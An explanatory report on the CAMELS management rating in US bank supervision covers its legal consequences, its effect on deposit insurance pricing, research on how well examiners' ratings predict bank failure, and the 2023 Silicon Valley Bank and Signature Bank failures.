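# Management ratings in bank supervision and governance warning signs at AI developers

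## What the management rating is and what it sets in motion

Bank supervisors in the United States send examiners into banks to read loan files and board papers, question staff and grade what they find from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Most of the grades cover things that eventually show up in a bank's accounts: its capital, loan quality, earnings, ready cash and exposure to swings in interest rates and other prices. The management rating is an examiner's judgement of how well the board and executives run the bank and control its risks, and nobody can compute it from a balance sheet.

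The management rating raises the question, which also applies well outside banking, of whether a judgement about how a firm is run can warn of trouble before its financial results do. There is decent reason to think it can. A bank that lends carelessly during a boom can report good profits for years, because the bad loans have not had time to default. An examiner who finds that nobody reviews the loan officers' decisions has learned something that the profits do not yet show. But the examiner may only have found untidy paperwork at a sound bank.

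The same question applies to AI developers, but outsiders have fewer numbers to work with. They have no agreed accounts of the risk a company runs when it trains the most capable general-purpose models. They do see boards fall out with chief executives, safety staff resign, employees blow the whistle and companies drop commitments. US banking is a useful place to start because supervisors there have graded management since 1979 and the grade has legal consequences.

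### Examinations and the CAMELS system

Three federal agencies share most of the work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. They must generally conduct a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, and the findings are the main basis for the ratings, according to Independent Banker's *Comment Letter to the Fed and FDIC on RFI Concerning CAMELS Ratings*. The U.S. Code's *12 USC 1820* allows certain small banks to go 18 months between examinations if, among other conditions, the last examination found them well managed, so the judgement about management affects how soon examiners return.

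The supervisors agree on common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In November 1979 it adopted a rating system usually called CAMEL, after the initials of its five components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. A revision in December 1996 added a sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, and CAMEL became CAMELS. The revised text, the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), also put more emphasis on risk management in every component, most of all in management. Examiners had tested the new version in 185 examinations between July and October of that year and found few significant differences from the old ratings.

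Each component gets its own grade. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. Asset quality depends mostly on whether borrowers will repay. Liquidity is the ability to meet withdrawals and other payments when they are due. Sensitivity to market risk is how much a change in interest rates, exchange rates or other prices could hurt earnings or capital.

The examiners then give the bank a single composite rating, also from 1 to 5. They weigh the six components according to the bank's circumstances rather than averaging them, and they may consider anything else that bears significantly on the bank's soundness. The bank's directors and senior managers learn both the composite and the component ratings, but the public does not.

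| Grade | Management rating | Composite rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong board and executives, who consistently identify and control all significant risks | Sound in every respect |
| 2 | Satisfactory, with minor weaknesses that do not threaten the bank's soundness | Fundamentally sound, generally with no component worse than 3 |
| 3 | Needs improvement; the managers' or directors' abilities may not match the bank's type, size or condition | Some supervisory concern, but failure appears unlikely |
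| 4 | Deficient, with excessive risk; the bank may need new managers or directors | Unsafe practices or conditions; failure is a distinct possibility |
| 5 | Critically deficient; the board and managers have not shown that they can correct the problems | Extremely unsafe; failure is highly probable |

Most of the legal consequences depend on whether a rating is "satisfactory," meaning 2 or better. A bank rated 3 on the management component can still have a composite rating of 2.

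In 1996 the FFIEC wrote that management "is given special consideration when assigning a composite rating" because a bank's overall risk depends heavily on whether its managers can respond to changing conditions and to the dangers of new products. Examiners seem to have followed this instruction. The agencies later analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025, and the FFIEC reported in the Federal Register in May 2026 that management appeared to have been the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

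The same notice proposed deleting the "special consideration" sentence. On 4 December the FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions to the system and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. OCC examiners will keep using the existing version until the OCC completes its own process, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

### What examiners look for

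The 1996 text separates the job of the board from that of the executives. Directors need not take part in daily operations, but they must give clear guidance on how much risk is acceptable and make sure that suitable policies exist. Senior managers turn the board's goals and limits into working rules. To grade how well both groups do this, the FFIEC gave examiners twelve factors:

- the level and quality of oversight by the board and management, across all the bank's activities
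- their ability to plan for, and respond to, risks from changing business conditions or new products
- the adequacy of internal policies and controls for significant activities, and whether staff follow them
- the accuracy, timeliness and effectiveness of management information and risk monitoring
- audits and internal controls good enough to keep financial reports reliable, safeguard assets and secure compliance with laws and internal policies
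- compliance with laws and regulations
- responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisors
- management depth and succession, meaning whether capable people stand ready to take over
- the extent to which a dominant individual or a concentration of authority sways the board and management, or could do so
- reasonable pay policies and the avoidance of self-dealing, where insiders use the bank for their own benefit
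- a demonstrated willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs
- the bank's overall performance and risk profile

The list is in no order of importance, and examiners could add to it. Their expectations also depend on the bank. A small lender with traditional business and closely involved directors can earn a good rating with fairly basic controls, while a large, complex one needs detailed, formal systems.

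Examiners can check several of these factors in a bank's records. They can count overdue audit recommendations, or compare the terms of a director's loan with those ordinary customers get. Dominant influence is harder to check this way. A board that never votes against its chief executive may be captive or may have a good chief executive, and an examiner probably has to talk to the people involved to tell which. Commenters on the 1996 draft complained about this kind of subjectivity. The FFIEC answered that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated" and relied on the examiners' experience and their knowledge of the bank. It also left statistical comparisons with similar banks out of the rating definitions, because it did not want examiners to depend on them too heavily to justify a grade.

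The last factor on the list, the bank's overall performance, complicates using the management rating as an early warning, because the rating can then partly repeat the bank's financial results. A bank with heavy loan losses will tend to get a poor management grade partly because of the losses. Under the 1996 text, examiners also consider management's ability to identify, measure, monitor and control risk when they grade each of the other five components. All six ratings therefore mix hard information with soft information (knowledge about a firm that takes judgement to gather and read). Any comparison of how well the components predict failure has to account for that overlap.

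The FFIEC noted that the management and composite ratings also generally reflect the findings of specialist examiners, who review a bank's information systems, trust business and compliance with consumer law, among other areas. A bank could therefore receive a worse management rating for a consumer-law problem that posed little danger to its solvency. Such a problem may be useful evidence of how the bank is run, but it is less obviously useful for predicting whether the bank will fail.

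### "Well managed" status and the price of insurance

The most direct consequence of a 3 for management is that the bank loses its legal status as "well managed" under the Bank Holding Company Act. That status requires a composite rating of 1 or 2 and, where examiners grade management separately, at least a satisfactory management grade. A bank with a composite of 2 and a management rating of 3 fails the test, however strong its capital.

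Losing well-managed status matters most to groups that want to expand. A financial holding company, a banking group with permission to run businesses such as insurance and securities underwriting, must keep all its banks well managed. If one loses that status, the group must agree a correction plan with the Federal Reserve. Until it fixes the problem, it needs the Fed's approval to use its wider permission to add activities or buy companies. If the problem lasts beyond 180 days, the Fed can order the group to sell the bank. Similarly, a supervisor may approve a merger across state lines only if the resulting bank will be well capitalized and well managed.

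The management rating also affects how much a bank pays the FDIC for deposit insurance, since riskier banks pay more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets out the formula for established small banks, broadly those with under $10 billion in assets and at least five years of federal insurance. The formula combines seven financial ratios with a weighted average of the six CAMELS grades. Capital and management each count for 25 percent of that average, asset quality for 20 percent, and earnings, liquidity and market sensitivity for 10 percent each.

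Take a bank with a 2 on every component. Its weighted average is 2.00. Suppose that examiners lower management to 3 and leave everything else alone:

(0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 2) = 2.25

The formula multiplies the average by 1.519 to get basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so the increase is:

0.25 × 1.519 ≈ 0.38 basis points a year

The bank pays this rate on its assessment base, which is roughly its assets less its tangible equity. The extra cost is about $38,000 a year for each $1 billion of that base. The penalty is modest, since a small bank with a composite of 1 or 2 starts from a rate of 5 to 18 basis points, or $500,000 to $1.8 million on the same base. A fall of 0.3 percentage points in the leverage ratio, a basic measure of capital against assets, would add about the same amount. Some banks would pay nothing extra, because their formula result is so far below the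 5-basis-point minimum that the minimum applies both before and after the downgrade.

The cost rises sharply if a lower management grade also lowers the composite. With a composite of 3, the permitted range becomes 8 to 32 basis points, so a bank that had been paying the minimum would owe at least $800,000 on each $1 billion, up from $500,000. The "special consideration" sentence therefore affected a bank's insurance bill more than the 25 percent weight did, at least for a bank near the bottom of the range.

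Large banks face a scorecard instead, though the weights on the six components are the same. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327* converts the weighted average, C, into a score with this equation:

S = 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1)

An average of 2.00 gives a score of 45, and 2.25 gives about 52. Because the equation squares the average, the same one-grade downgrade worsens the score more at a bank that is already weak. Moving from 3.00 to 3.25 adds about 10 points, compared with about 7 for moving from 2.00 to 2.25. The result makes up 30 percent of a wider performance score, so the downgrade has a smaller effect there.

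The overall range for small banks was still 5 to 32 basis points in 2026, the Kansas City Fed notes. That June, the FDIC proposed lowering small-bank rates by 2 basis points and raising the asset threshold from $10 billion to $30 billion.

### From an uncorrected grade to restrictions

Supervisors can also restrict what a bank does, and their most rigid powers to do so depend on the bank's capital. Prompt corrective action, which Congress enacted in 1991, tightens restrictions as a bank's capital falls. Section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code divides banks into five categories: well capitalized, adequately capitalized, undercapitalized, significantly undercapitalized and critically undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not let its assets grow, and it generally may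 not buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must take at least one measure from a list that includes forcing the bank to sell shares, capping the interest it pays on deposits and dismissing directors or senior executives. Regulators set the level of tangible equity at which a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, and they may not set it below 2 percent of total assets. A critically undercapitalized bank goes to a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the supervisor and the FDIC agree that another action would be better and put the reasons in writing.

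A bank can also move down this ladder when its capital has not fallen at all. The route runs through two statutes. The first is section 1818(b)(8), in the part of the law that governs cease-and-desist orders, which the Federal Reserve reprints in its regulatory service. The second is subsection (g) of the prompt corrective action law itself. The steps are these:

1. In the latest examination report, the bank receives a less-than-satisfactory rating for management, which means a 3, 4 or 5. A poor rating for asset quality, earnings or liquidity would do as well. Capital is not on the list, since it has the ladder to itself. Market sensitivity is missing too, presumably because the component did not exist when Congress wrote the provision.
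2. The bank does not correct the deficiency. Section 1818(b)(8) sets no deadline for this.
3. The supervisor may then deem the bank to be engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice", the standard ground for enforcement in US banking law. The poor rating and the failure to correct it are enough, and the supervisor does not have to point to a loss.
4. After giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the supervisor may treat the bank more severely than its capital alone would justify.

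The effect of the fourth step depends on the bank's capital category. The supervisor can reclassify a well capitalized bank as adequately capitalized. The bank's capital has not changed, but it now needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which are funds that middlemen place with banks. If the bank was only adequately capitalized before, the supervisor can apply one or more of the rules for undercapitalized banks, including the limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches, but it cannot demand a capital restoration plan.

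An undercapitalized bank faces the measures meant for significantly undercapitalized ones. These include a new board election and the dismissal of directors or senior executives who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized. An executive who contests such a dismissal must prove that staying on would materially strengthen the bank's ability to correct the unsafe practice.

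The supervisor can also use the finding from the third step to seek a cease-and-desist order, with or without changing the bank's capital category. It serves a notice of charges, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later unless the bank consents. The order can restrict the bank's growth, make it dispose of particular loans or assets, cancel contracts, limit its activities or require it to hire qualified officers whom the supervisor has approved. A companion provision of the U.S. Code, on safety and soundness standards, also lets supervisors order a correction and limit asset growth until the bank has made it.

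This power lets supervisors act on a judgement about management, but Congress limited it. A supervisor must act when a bank's capital falls, but may choose whether to act on a poor management rating. The bank first gets a chance to correct the problem, and then a chance to be heard. The supervisor can move the bank down only one capital category at a time, and nothing in subsection (g) lets it treat a bank as critically undercapitalized because of its management, so the 90-day deadline for a receiver still depends on capital. This seems sensible, because an examiner's view of a board can be wrong in ways that are hard to demonstrate, and closing a bank is hard to undo.

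Banks also react to ratings when supervisors have not ordered them to. In its May 2026 Federal Register notice, the FFIEC cited Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who tried to control for other influences and found substantially lower loan growth at downgraded banks. It also cited Kiser and colleagues (2016), who found that during the financial crisis, downgraded small banks expanded their business and commercial property lending less than those with healthy ratings. Both results concern CAMELS downgrades in general, not just downgrades of the management rating.

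If a downgrade does make a bank more cautious, the rating becomes harder to judge as a forecast. If a bank gets a 4 for management, replaces its chief executive, stops growing and survives, the rating will look like a false alarm in the data, even though it may have saved the bank.

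## How well examiners' judgements have predicted bank failure

Economists, many of them employed by the supervisors, have compared examiners' confidential ratings with what later happened to the banks. The composite rating is very good at identifying banks that will fail within a year, but much less good at identifying failures four or five years ahead. There is less evidence on the management rating alone. That evidence is broadly favourable, but most of it concerns how well the rating predicts bad loans, later ratings and enforcement rather than failure.

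### The composite rating in the last year before failure

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. These covered around 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed. The average composite rating in the sample was 1.8. Among failing banks it worsened by about 2.5 grades over the last five years, and it averaged 4.5 in the final year. The ratings were distributed as follows:

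| Composite rating | Surviving banks | Failing banks, within five years of failure | Failing banks, within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 90% | 52% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 or 5 | 3% | 37% | 87% |

These shares give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a sign is among firms heading for trouble than among the rest. For a rating of 4 or 5:

within one year of failure: 0.87 ÷ 0.03 = 29

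within five years of failure: 0.37 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 12

The 3 percent is the sum of two rounded figures, so the first ratio could be anywhere from about 22 to 44. A rating of 4 or 5 is strong evidence at any value in that range.

A bank with a 4 or 5 still had a better than 90 percent chance of surviving the year, because failure is rare. Only about 0.29 percent of the observations in the sample came within a year of a failure. That base rate corresponds to odds of about 0.0029 to 1, and multiplying by 29 gives odds of 0.084 to 1, or a failure probability of about 8 percent.

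Banks rated 5 are much more likely to fail than banks rated 4. A rating of 5 was about 70 times as common among banks in their last year before failure as among survivors, while a rating of 4 was between 8 and 9 times as common. Correia and colleagues estimate that about 6 percent of banks rated 4 fail within three years, compared with 30 percent of banks rated 5.

Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, found a similar pattern with a hazard model. This kind of model estimates the chance that a bank which has survived so far will fail in the next short interval. In the proportional version they used, each characteristic multiplies a baseline risk:

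h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline, x is the bank's ratings and other characteristics, which can change over time, and β is the weight on each, estimated from the data. Ratings helped explain failure, and a downgrade raised the risk more when the bank's rating was already weak.

By the same arithmetic, a rating of 1 or 2 cuts the odds of failure within a year by more than nine-tenths, because such ratings were 0.08 times as common in the last year before failure as among survivors (0.07 ÷ 0.90). Over five years the ratio is 0.58 (0.52 ÷ 0.90), which cuts the odds by less than half. The five-year figure overstates how well the ratings predicted failure earlier on, because it includes the last year, when most failing banks had already received a 4 or 5. If that year supplies about a fifth of the observations, roughly 63 percent of the failing banks' observations from the previous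 four years still showed a 1 or 2.

### Ratings against financial measures

A simple financial model might predict bank failure as well as examiners do, and it would cost much less. Correia and colleagues compared the two using a standard measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen bank that will fail as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that will not, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

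The financial model used three measures from banks' public reports: income relative to assets, reliance on fixed-term deposits (a relatively expensive kind of funding) and loan growth over the previous three years. Every version also accounted for the bank's age. The scores below come from forecasts that used only data available at the time.

| When the bank fails | Composite rating | Financial measures | Both together |
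|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

One year ahead, the ratings could identify about 75 percent of the failing banks while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the others. Four to five years ahead, they predicted failure less well than loan growth alone, which scored 0.738.

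Ratings were a poor lead indicator (a measure that worsens before the trouble it is meant to predict) during lending booms, when an examiner's judgement ought to be most useful. The banks with the fastest loan growth were the most likely to fail over the next five years, but their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. The share of banks rated 3, 4 or 5 stayed historically low from 2000 to 2007, while credit was growing historically fast. Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may have neglected the risk, as investors did, or may have seen it and held back because restricting a profitable, growing bank is politically damaging if the bank turns out to be sound.

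The AUC understates how much examiners' ratings add to short-run predictions. Precision, the share of flagged banks that do fail, is a useful measure for rare events. Averaged over different cut-offs, precision at a one-year horizon was 0.19 for ratings, 0.18 for the financial measures and 0.32 for the two combined. Random flagging would score below 0.01. Ratings and financial measures therefore seem to identify partly different failing banks, or at least to rule out different false alarms.

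Examiners also influence the financial data with which their judgement is compared, because they can press a bank to recognise losses that it has been avoiding. In the quarter after an examination, banks within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising their reported equity downwards, against 3 percent for surviving banks. The financial model predicted failure almost as well when the researchers used the figures banks had first submitted instead of the revised ones. But banks submitted those first figures knowing that examiners would check them. With weaker supervision, banks might report less honestly and the model might be less accurate.

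### How quickly ratings go stale

Examiners visit once every 12 to 18 months, while banks file accounts every quarter. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) measured how much less accurately ratings predicted failure as they aged in the late 1980s, when many banks went years without an examination.

They took the ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987, along with 244 failures between April 1988 and March 1990. For comparison, they built a model from seven financial ratios and fitted it to failures from an earlier period. The ratios covered capital, asset quality, earnings and liquidity, which were all the components of the rating at that time except management. They ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted how many of the failures fell in the worst 10 percent. Picking banks at random would catch about 10 percent of the failures.

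| Ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ages | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Recent ratings predicted failure slightly better than the model did, but ratings more than two quarters old were clearly worse than the model. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings relied on data from 1986 or earlier, the ratings predicted 59 percent of the failures, compared with 95 percent for the model.

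The near-tie between fresh ratings and the model is perhaps more surprising than the decline in accuracy as ratings age. Examiners had seen the loan files and met the managers, yet their ratings beat seven published ratios by only two percentage points. Cole and Gunther partly explain this by noting that a recent examination also corrects the accounts used in the model. They add that the ratings were never designed to forecast failure, and that a five-grade scale can rank thousands of banks only coarsely.

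Outdated ratings are probably less of a problem now. In 1991 Congress made regular examinations mandatory, and in the 2000 to 2023 data examiners returned to banks in their last year after an average of 177 days. Outdated ratings also do not explain why ratings predict failure poorly over long horizons. When Correia and colleagues used only the dates of examinations, so that every rating was new, the gap between ratings and financial measures was about the same. A new rating seems to describe a bank's present condition well but to be a weak guide to how its lending policy will affect it later.

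### The management rating on its own

All the figures so far are for the composite rating. Correia and colleagues also plot each component rating for failing banks, and report that all of them worsened as failure approached. Capital, asset quality and earnings ratings worsened most often, while liquidity ratings worsened more slowly. They do not single out the management rating as worsening early, and their forecasting tests use only the composite.

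The most direct evidence comes from *Grading bank managers* (2023), which links better management ratings to fewer bad loans later and a lower likelihood of failure. The link with performance was stronger when the economy was more uncertain. Banks also did better later if examiners rated management above the bank's composite rating, and worse if they rated it below. Wheelock and Wilson found that ratings of specific components, as well as the composite, helped predict failure.

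Gaul and Jones (2021), at the OCC, examined ratings from 1984 to 2020 and found that the management rating significantly predicted banks' later performance and measures of risk that supervisors care about. In a sample that long, though, a statistically significant effect can still be small. Calomiris and Carlson studied national bank examiners in the 1890s, before federal deposit insurance existed, and found that the examiners' subjective views of managers and assets helped in gauging a bank's condition.

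A simple correlation between management ratings and bank failure is hard to interpret because the management rating may reflect the rest of the examination. A former regional counsel for the FDIC, writing in Banking Exchange's *Let's take CAMELS out for a test drive*, recalled that the other components had historically driven the management rating at community banks. By this account, excellent managers with many bad loans would still get a poor rating of 4 or 5. This is one lawyer's recollection, but it fits the 1996 definition of the rating. If the management rating mostly reflects the other components, it will predict failure for the same reasons that bad loans do, and a supervisor could drop it and lose little.

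*Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking* (Dahl and Coster, 2022) used the component ratings to build a measure of management that was statistically independent of the more quantitative information. For example, most banks with 3s for capital, assets and earnings might also get a 3 for management. If one of them gets a 2 instead, the examiner has presumably seen something in its managers that the other grades do not capture. The measure uses only this difference between a bank's management rating and the one its other ratings would predict.

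In a sample of 27,484 observations on commercial banks from 2011 to 2017, a better score on this measure made later upgrades of the other, relatively objective components more likely and downgrades less likely. The results held in tests that allowed for the possibility that supervisors do not assign examiners to banks at random. This is good evidence that the management rating contains information the other components lack. But the outcome is another examiner's grade, and that examiner may have been influenced by reading the earlier report.

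Their second test looked at decisions made by banks' parent companies. Using 21,259 observations on banks in multi-bank groups from 1999 to 2017, they found that parents were more likely to send resources to subsidiaries whose managers were rated highly. The parents' executives may have formed the same view of those managers independently, which would support the examiners' judgement. They may also have been reacting to the rating itself, since a bank with a poor rating faces more restrictions on how it can use the resources.

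Cowhey, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Sentiment in Bank Examination Reports and Bank Outcomes*, went behind the grades to the written reports. They collected about 5,500 reports on small and medium-sized banks from 2004 to 2016 and scored the language of each section. The simplest version of the score is:

(positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

A management section with 30 positive words and 50 negative ones would score −0.25. The paper also tests versions of the score that give more weight to unusual words or allow for qualifiers such as "not" and "slightly." It compares several word lists because a word like "liability" is negative in ordinary English but neutral in banking.

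They then tested whether the tone of a section predicted anything beyond the ratings themselves. The tone of the management section predicted later supervisory actions against the bank, mainly among banks with better ratings. The tone of the asset quality and earnings sections predicted problem loans and profits, mainly among banks with worse ratings. So examiners seem to write down worries about managers while the grade still looks fine, roughly as an early warning should work. But here again, supervisors decide on the actions. A critical paragraph about the board may lead to an enforcement order because it was correct, or because the same agency wrote both.

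The older studies also need some care because their management grades did not measure quite the same thing as later ones. The San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions* notes that most of the academic literature used data from before 1997, when the revised definitions took effect.

### Whether examiners foresee failures or decide them

A bank usually fails on the day that its supervisors close it. If the people who give a bank a 5 also choose that day, the accuracy of the ratings partly reflects their own decisions. All but 28 of the 557 commercial bank failures since 2000 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers to close banks. Before federal deposit insurance, failures were spread almost evenly over the week, because owners and depositors largely determined the timing. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 was a modern exception, because depositors' withdrawals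 forced its timing.

Correia and colleagues also found evidence that supervisors affect which banks fail. Federal and state examiners take turns leading examinations of many state-chartered banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination next and others for a state one. The two groups had looked similar before the crisis. Being assigned to stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points; the sample average was 3.4 percent. Among banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner.

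So two banks with similar loans could be recorded differently, one as a correctly predicted failure and the other as a survivor, because of a rota. This weakens the claim that a 96 percent AUC measures foresight alone, but it does not make the ratings arbitrary. Failing banks had lost most of their capital, and closing them cost the insurance fund an average of 23 cents per dollar of assets. Some of that cost comes from the closure process itself, but it is hard to believe that supervisors were mostly closing healthy banks.

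A better test would use an outcome that the examiner cannot easily change. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, looked at loans that a bank had made before the examination. A harsh rating may make a bank lend more carefully afterwards, but it can do little about loans already on the books. They first predicted each composite rating from the bank's financial data, its state and the date, and treated the remainder as the examiner's discretion:

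discretion = actual rating − predicted rating

When this remainder was positive (the examiner had been tougher than expected from the financial data), the bank's existing loans tended to get worse in the near term, and its next examination tended to produce a worse rating. A harsh rating makes banks more cautious, which should improve the next rating, so the second result is more persuasive than it may look. Examiners evidently learn something about banks that is not in the financial data, though this test does not isolate what they learn about management.

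The management rating may also affect how a bank is run. *Grading bank managers* finds that, at poorly performing banks, better ratings made the chief executive less likely to leave. A mistakenly good rating could help keep a bad manager in place, and the rating would then look worse as a predictor partly because people had relied on it.

### Differences between examiners

A bank's rating also depends on who gives it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compared federal and state examiners who rotated at the same banks, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did.

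They also found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision. This and the later finding that strictness caused failures during the crisis could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Years of lenience may have allowed more banks to become weak, and a strict examiner who arrives after the losses have happened will close weak banks that a lenient one would have left open. The comparison between states is less reliable than the one based on the rota, because lenient states could differ in other ways, such as their local economies.

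Individual examiners differ too. *Noisy Experts?* covers 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues simulated the ratings of a bank that deserved a 2 on its financial data. At each examination, it had a 4.2 percent chance of getting a 3 or worse purely because of which examiner it was assigned, and a 5.0 percent chance of getting a 1. The overall rate at which banks moved from a 2 to a 3 was 6.7 percent, so much of the apparent deterioration may be due to a change of examiner.

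Much of the disagreement came from management. The researchers found that examiners gave management about half the total weight when combining the six components into a composite, twice its share in the deposit insurance formula. Examiners also disagreed about the weights, so two of them could agree on every component and still give different composites. Because management makes up so much of the composite, the composite's good short-term record is also indirect evidence for the management rating, though it doesn't show how much that rating contributed.

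The errors affect banks' capital and lending. When a bank was rated one grade worse only because of which examiner it was assigned, it raised its capital by 24 percent of the typical level and cut its loan growth sharply within a year. Some of the effect lasted for three years. Banks in states with less predictable examiners also appeared to hold extra capital and lend less as a precaution.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, view examiners' discretion more favourably. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which the Federal Reserve grades on a separate scale. Earlier ratings, financial data and market data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in the composite rating. That figure probably overstates the role of hard data, because the earlier ratings already reflected examiners'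 judgement.

They argue that the gap between actual and predicted ratings partly reflects information, based on where the gap was largest. Examiners departed further from the predicted rating when they visited in person, and almost all of that difference came from privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed closer to the prediction. One would expect this pattern if examiners were picking up soft information on site. The effects are small, however. An in-person visit added 0.027 of a grade to the average departure, or about 12 percent of that average.

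Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners were consistently stricter than others, and that strictness varied greatly over time. Ratings were 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted during the financial crisis and 0.08 of a grade stricter in 2014. A 3 in one year may therefore not mean the same as a 3 in another, which would make a fixed grade less reliable as a trigger.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, because discretion can add both information and noise. *Noisy Experts?* has the more useful result in practice because it addresses whether more discretion helps. The examiners who departed furthest from the numbers were no better than their colleagues at predicting banks' outcomes. When Agarwal, Morais and colleagues recombined the same component ratings with limits on the weights, the new average predicted changes in loan performance better than the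 composite the examiners had given.

This evidence gives weaker support for full automation. Examiners' ratings outperformed a simple formula that used only financial data. A revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), also tested machine-learning models. These outperformed the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but could not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments. Moderate limits on the weight of subjective components still improved accuracy. The most likely explanation is that examiners learn something useful from meeting a bank's managers but then rely on it too heavily.

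## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023

On 10 March 2023 California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company had about $212 billion in assets. Two days later New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion. Both banks had grown very fast, depended on depositors whose balances exceeded the federal insurance limit, and failed when those depositors withdrew their money within days. Examiners had criticised risk management at both banks for years. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank kept a management rating of 2 until August 2022, and Signature kept the same rating until the day before it closed.

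Banks rarely fail so soon after a good rating, so the two cases are weak evidence of how accurate ratings are on average. They are useful because the supervisors published normally confidential material. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC, which supervised Signature, each released a review of its own work, with ratings and extracts from examination letters. Both reviews were written with hindsight, and each agency was judging itself, though the FDIC assigned its review to staff outside its supervision division.

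### The risk Silicon Valley Bank was taking

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those clients deposited the money they had raised, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. The bank put most of the money into long-term securities, the great majority of them issued or guaranteed by the US government or its agencies. These securities were unlikely to default, but they would lose market value if interest rates rose, and depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

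Banks measure this mismatch with the economic value of equity:

economic value of equity = present value of assets − present value of liabilities

A bank estimates how far this figure would fall if interest rates rose by, say, one percentage point. Suppose that a bank has $100 of assets, which would lose about 5 percent of their value, and $90 of deposits. If it assumes that depositors stay for about two years, the present value of the deposits falls by about 2 percent:

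loss = (5% × $100) − (2% × $90) = $3.20

If it assumes instead that they stay for about four years, the loss shrinks:

loss = (5% × $100) − (4% × $90) = $1.40

The bank has the same assets and deposits in both cases. Silicon Valley Bank had breached its own limits on this measure on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it similarly responded by assuming that its deposits would last longer. The evidence for the new assumption was poor, and the breaches soon returned. Between March and July 2022, the bank also removed its hedges against rising interest rates because its managers were more worried about losing income if rates fell.

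### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank, and when

The timeline below draws on ratings and other records that the Federal Reserve published. A supervisory finding is a written statement by examiners that a bank must correct a specific weakness. The Fed marks the most serious findings for immediate attention.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Management 2, composite 2; the letter asks for "significant efforts" on risk management |
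| April 2020 | Management 2, composite 2; the letter describes an immature risk function without enough authority or resources |
| February 2021 | The bank moves into the Fed's programme for large banks |
| May 2021 | Management 2, composite 2, liquidity 1 |
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity management; supervisors discuss a governance downgrade and postpone it |
| April 2022 | The chief risk officer leaves |
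| May 2022 | Three findings for immediate attention, on the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | Management 3, composite 3, liquidity 2; the parent company's governance grade is "Deficient-1" |
| November 2022 | Supervisors agree to lower market sensitivity from 2 to 3, but do not issue the rating before the failure |
| December 2022 | A new chief risk officer fills the post |
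| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closes with 31 findings open, about three times as many as its peers |

"Deficient-1" is the second-lowest of four grades on the scale for large holding companies, and a company that receives it no longer counts as well managed.

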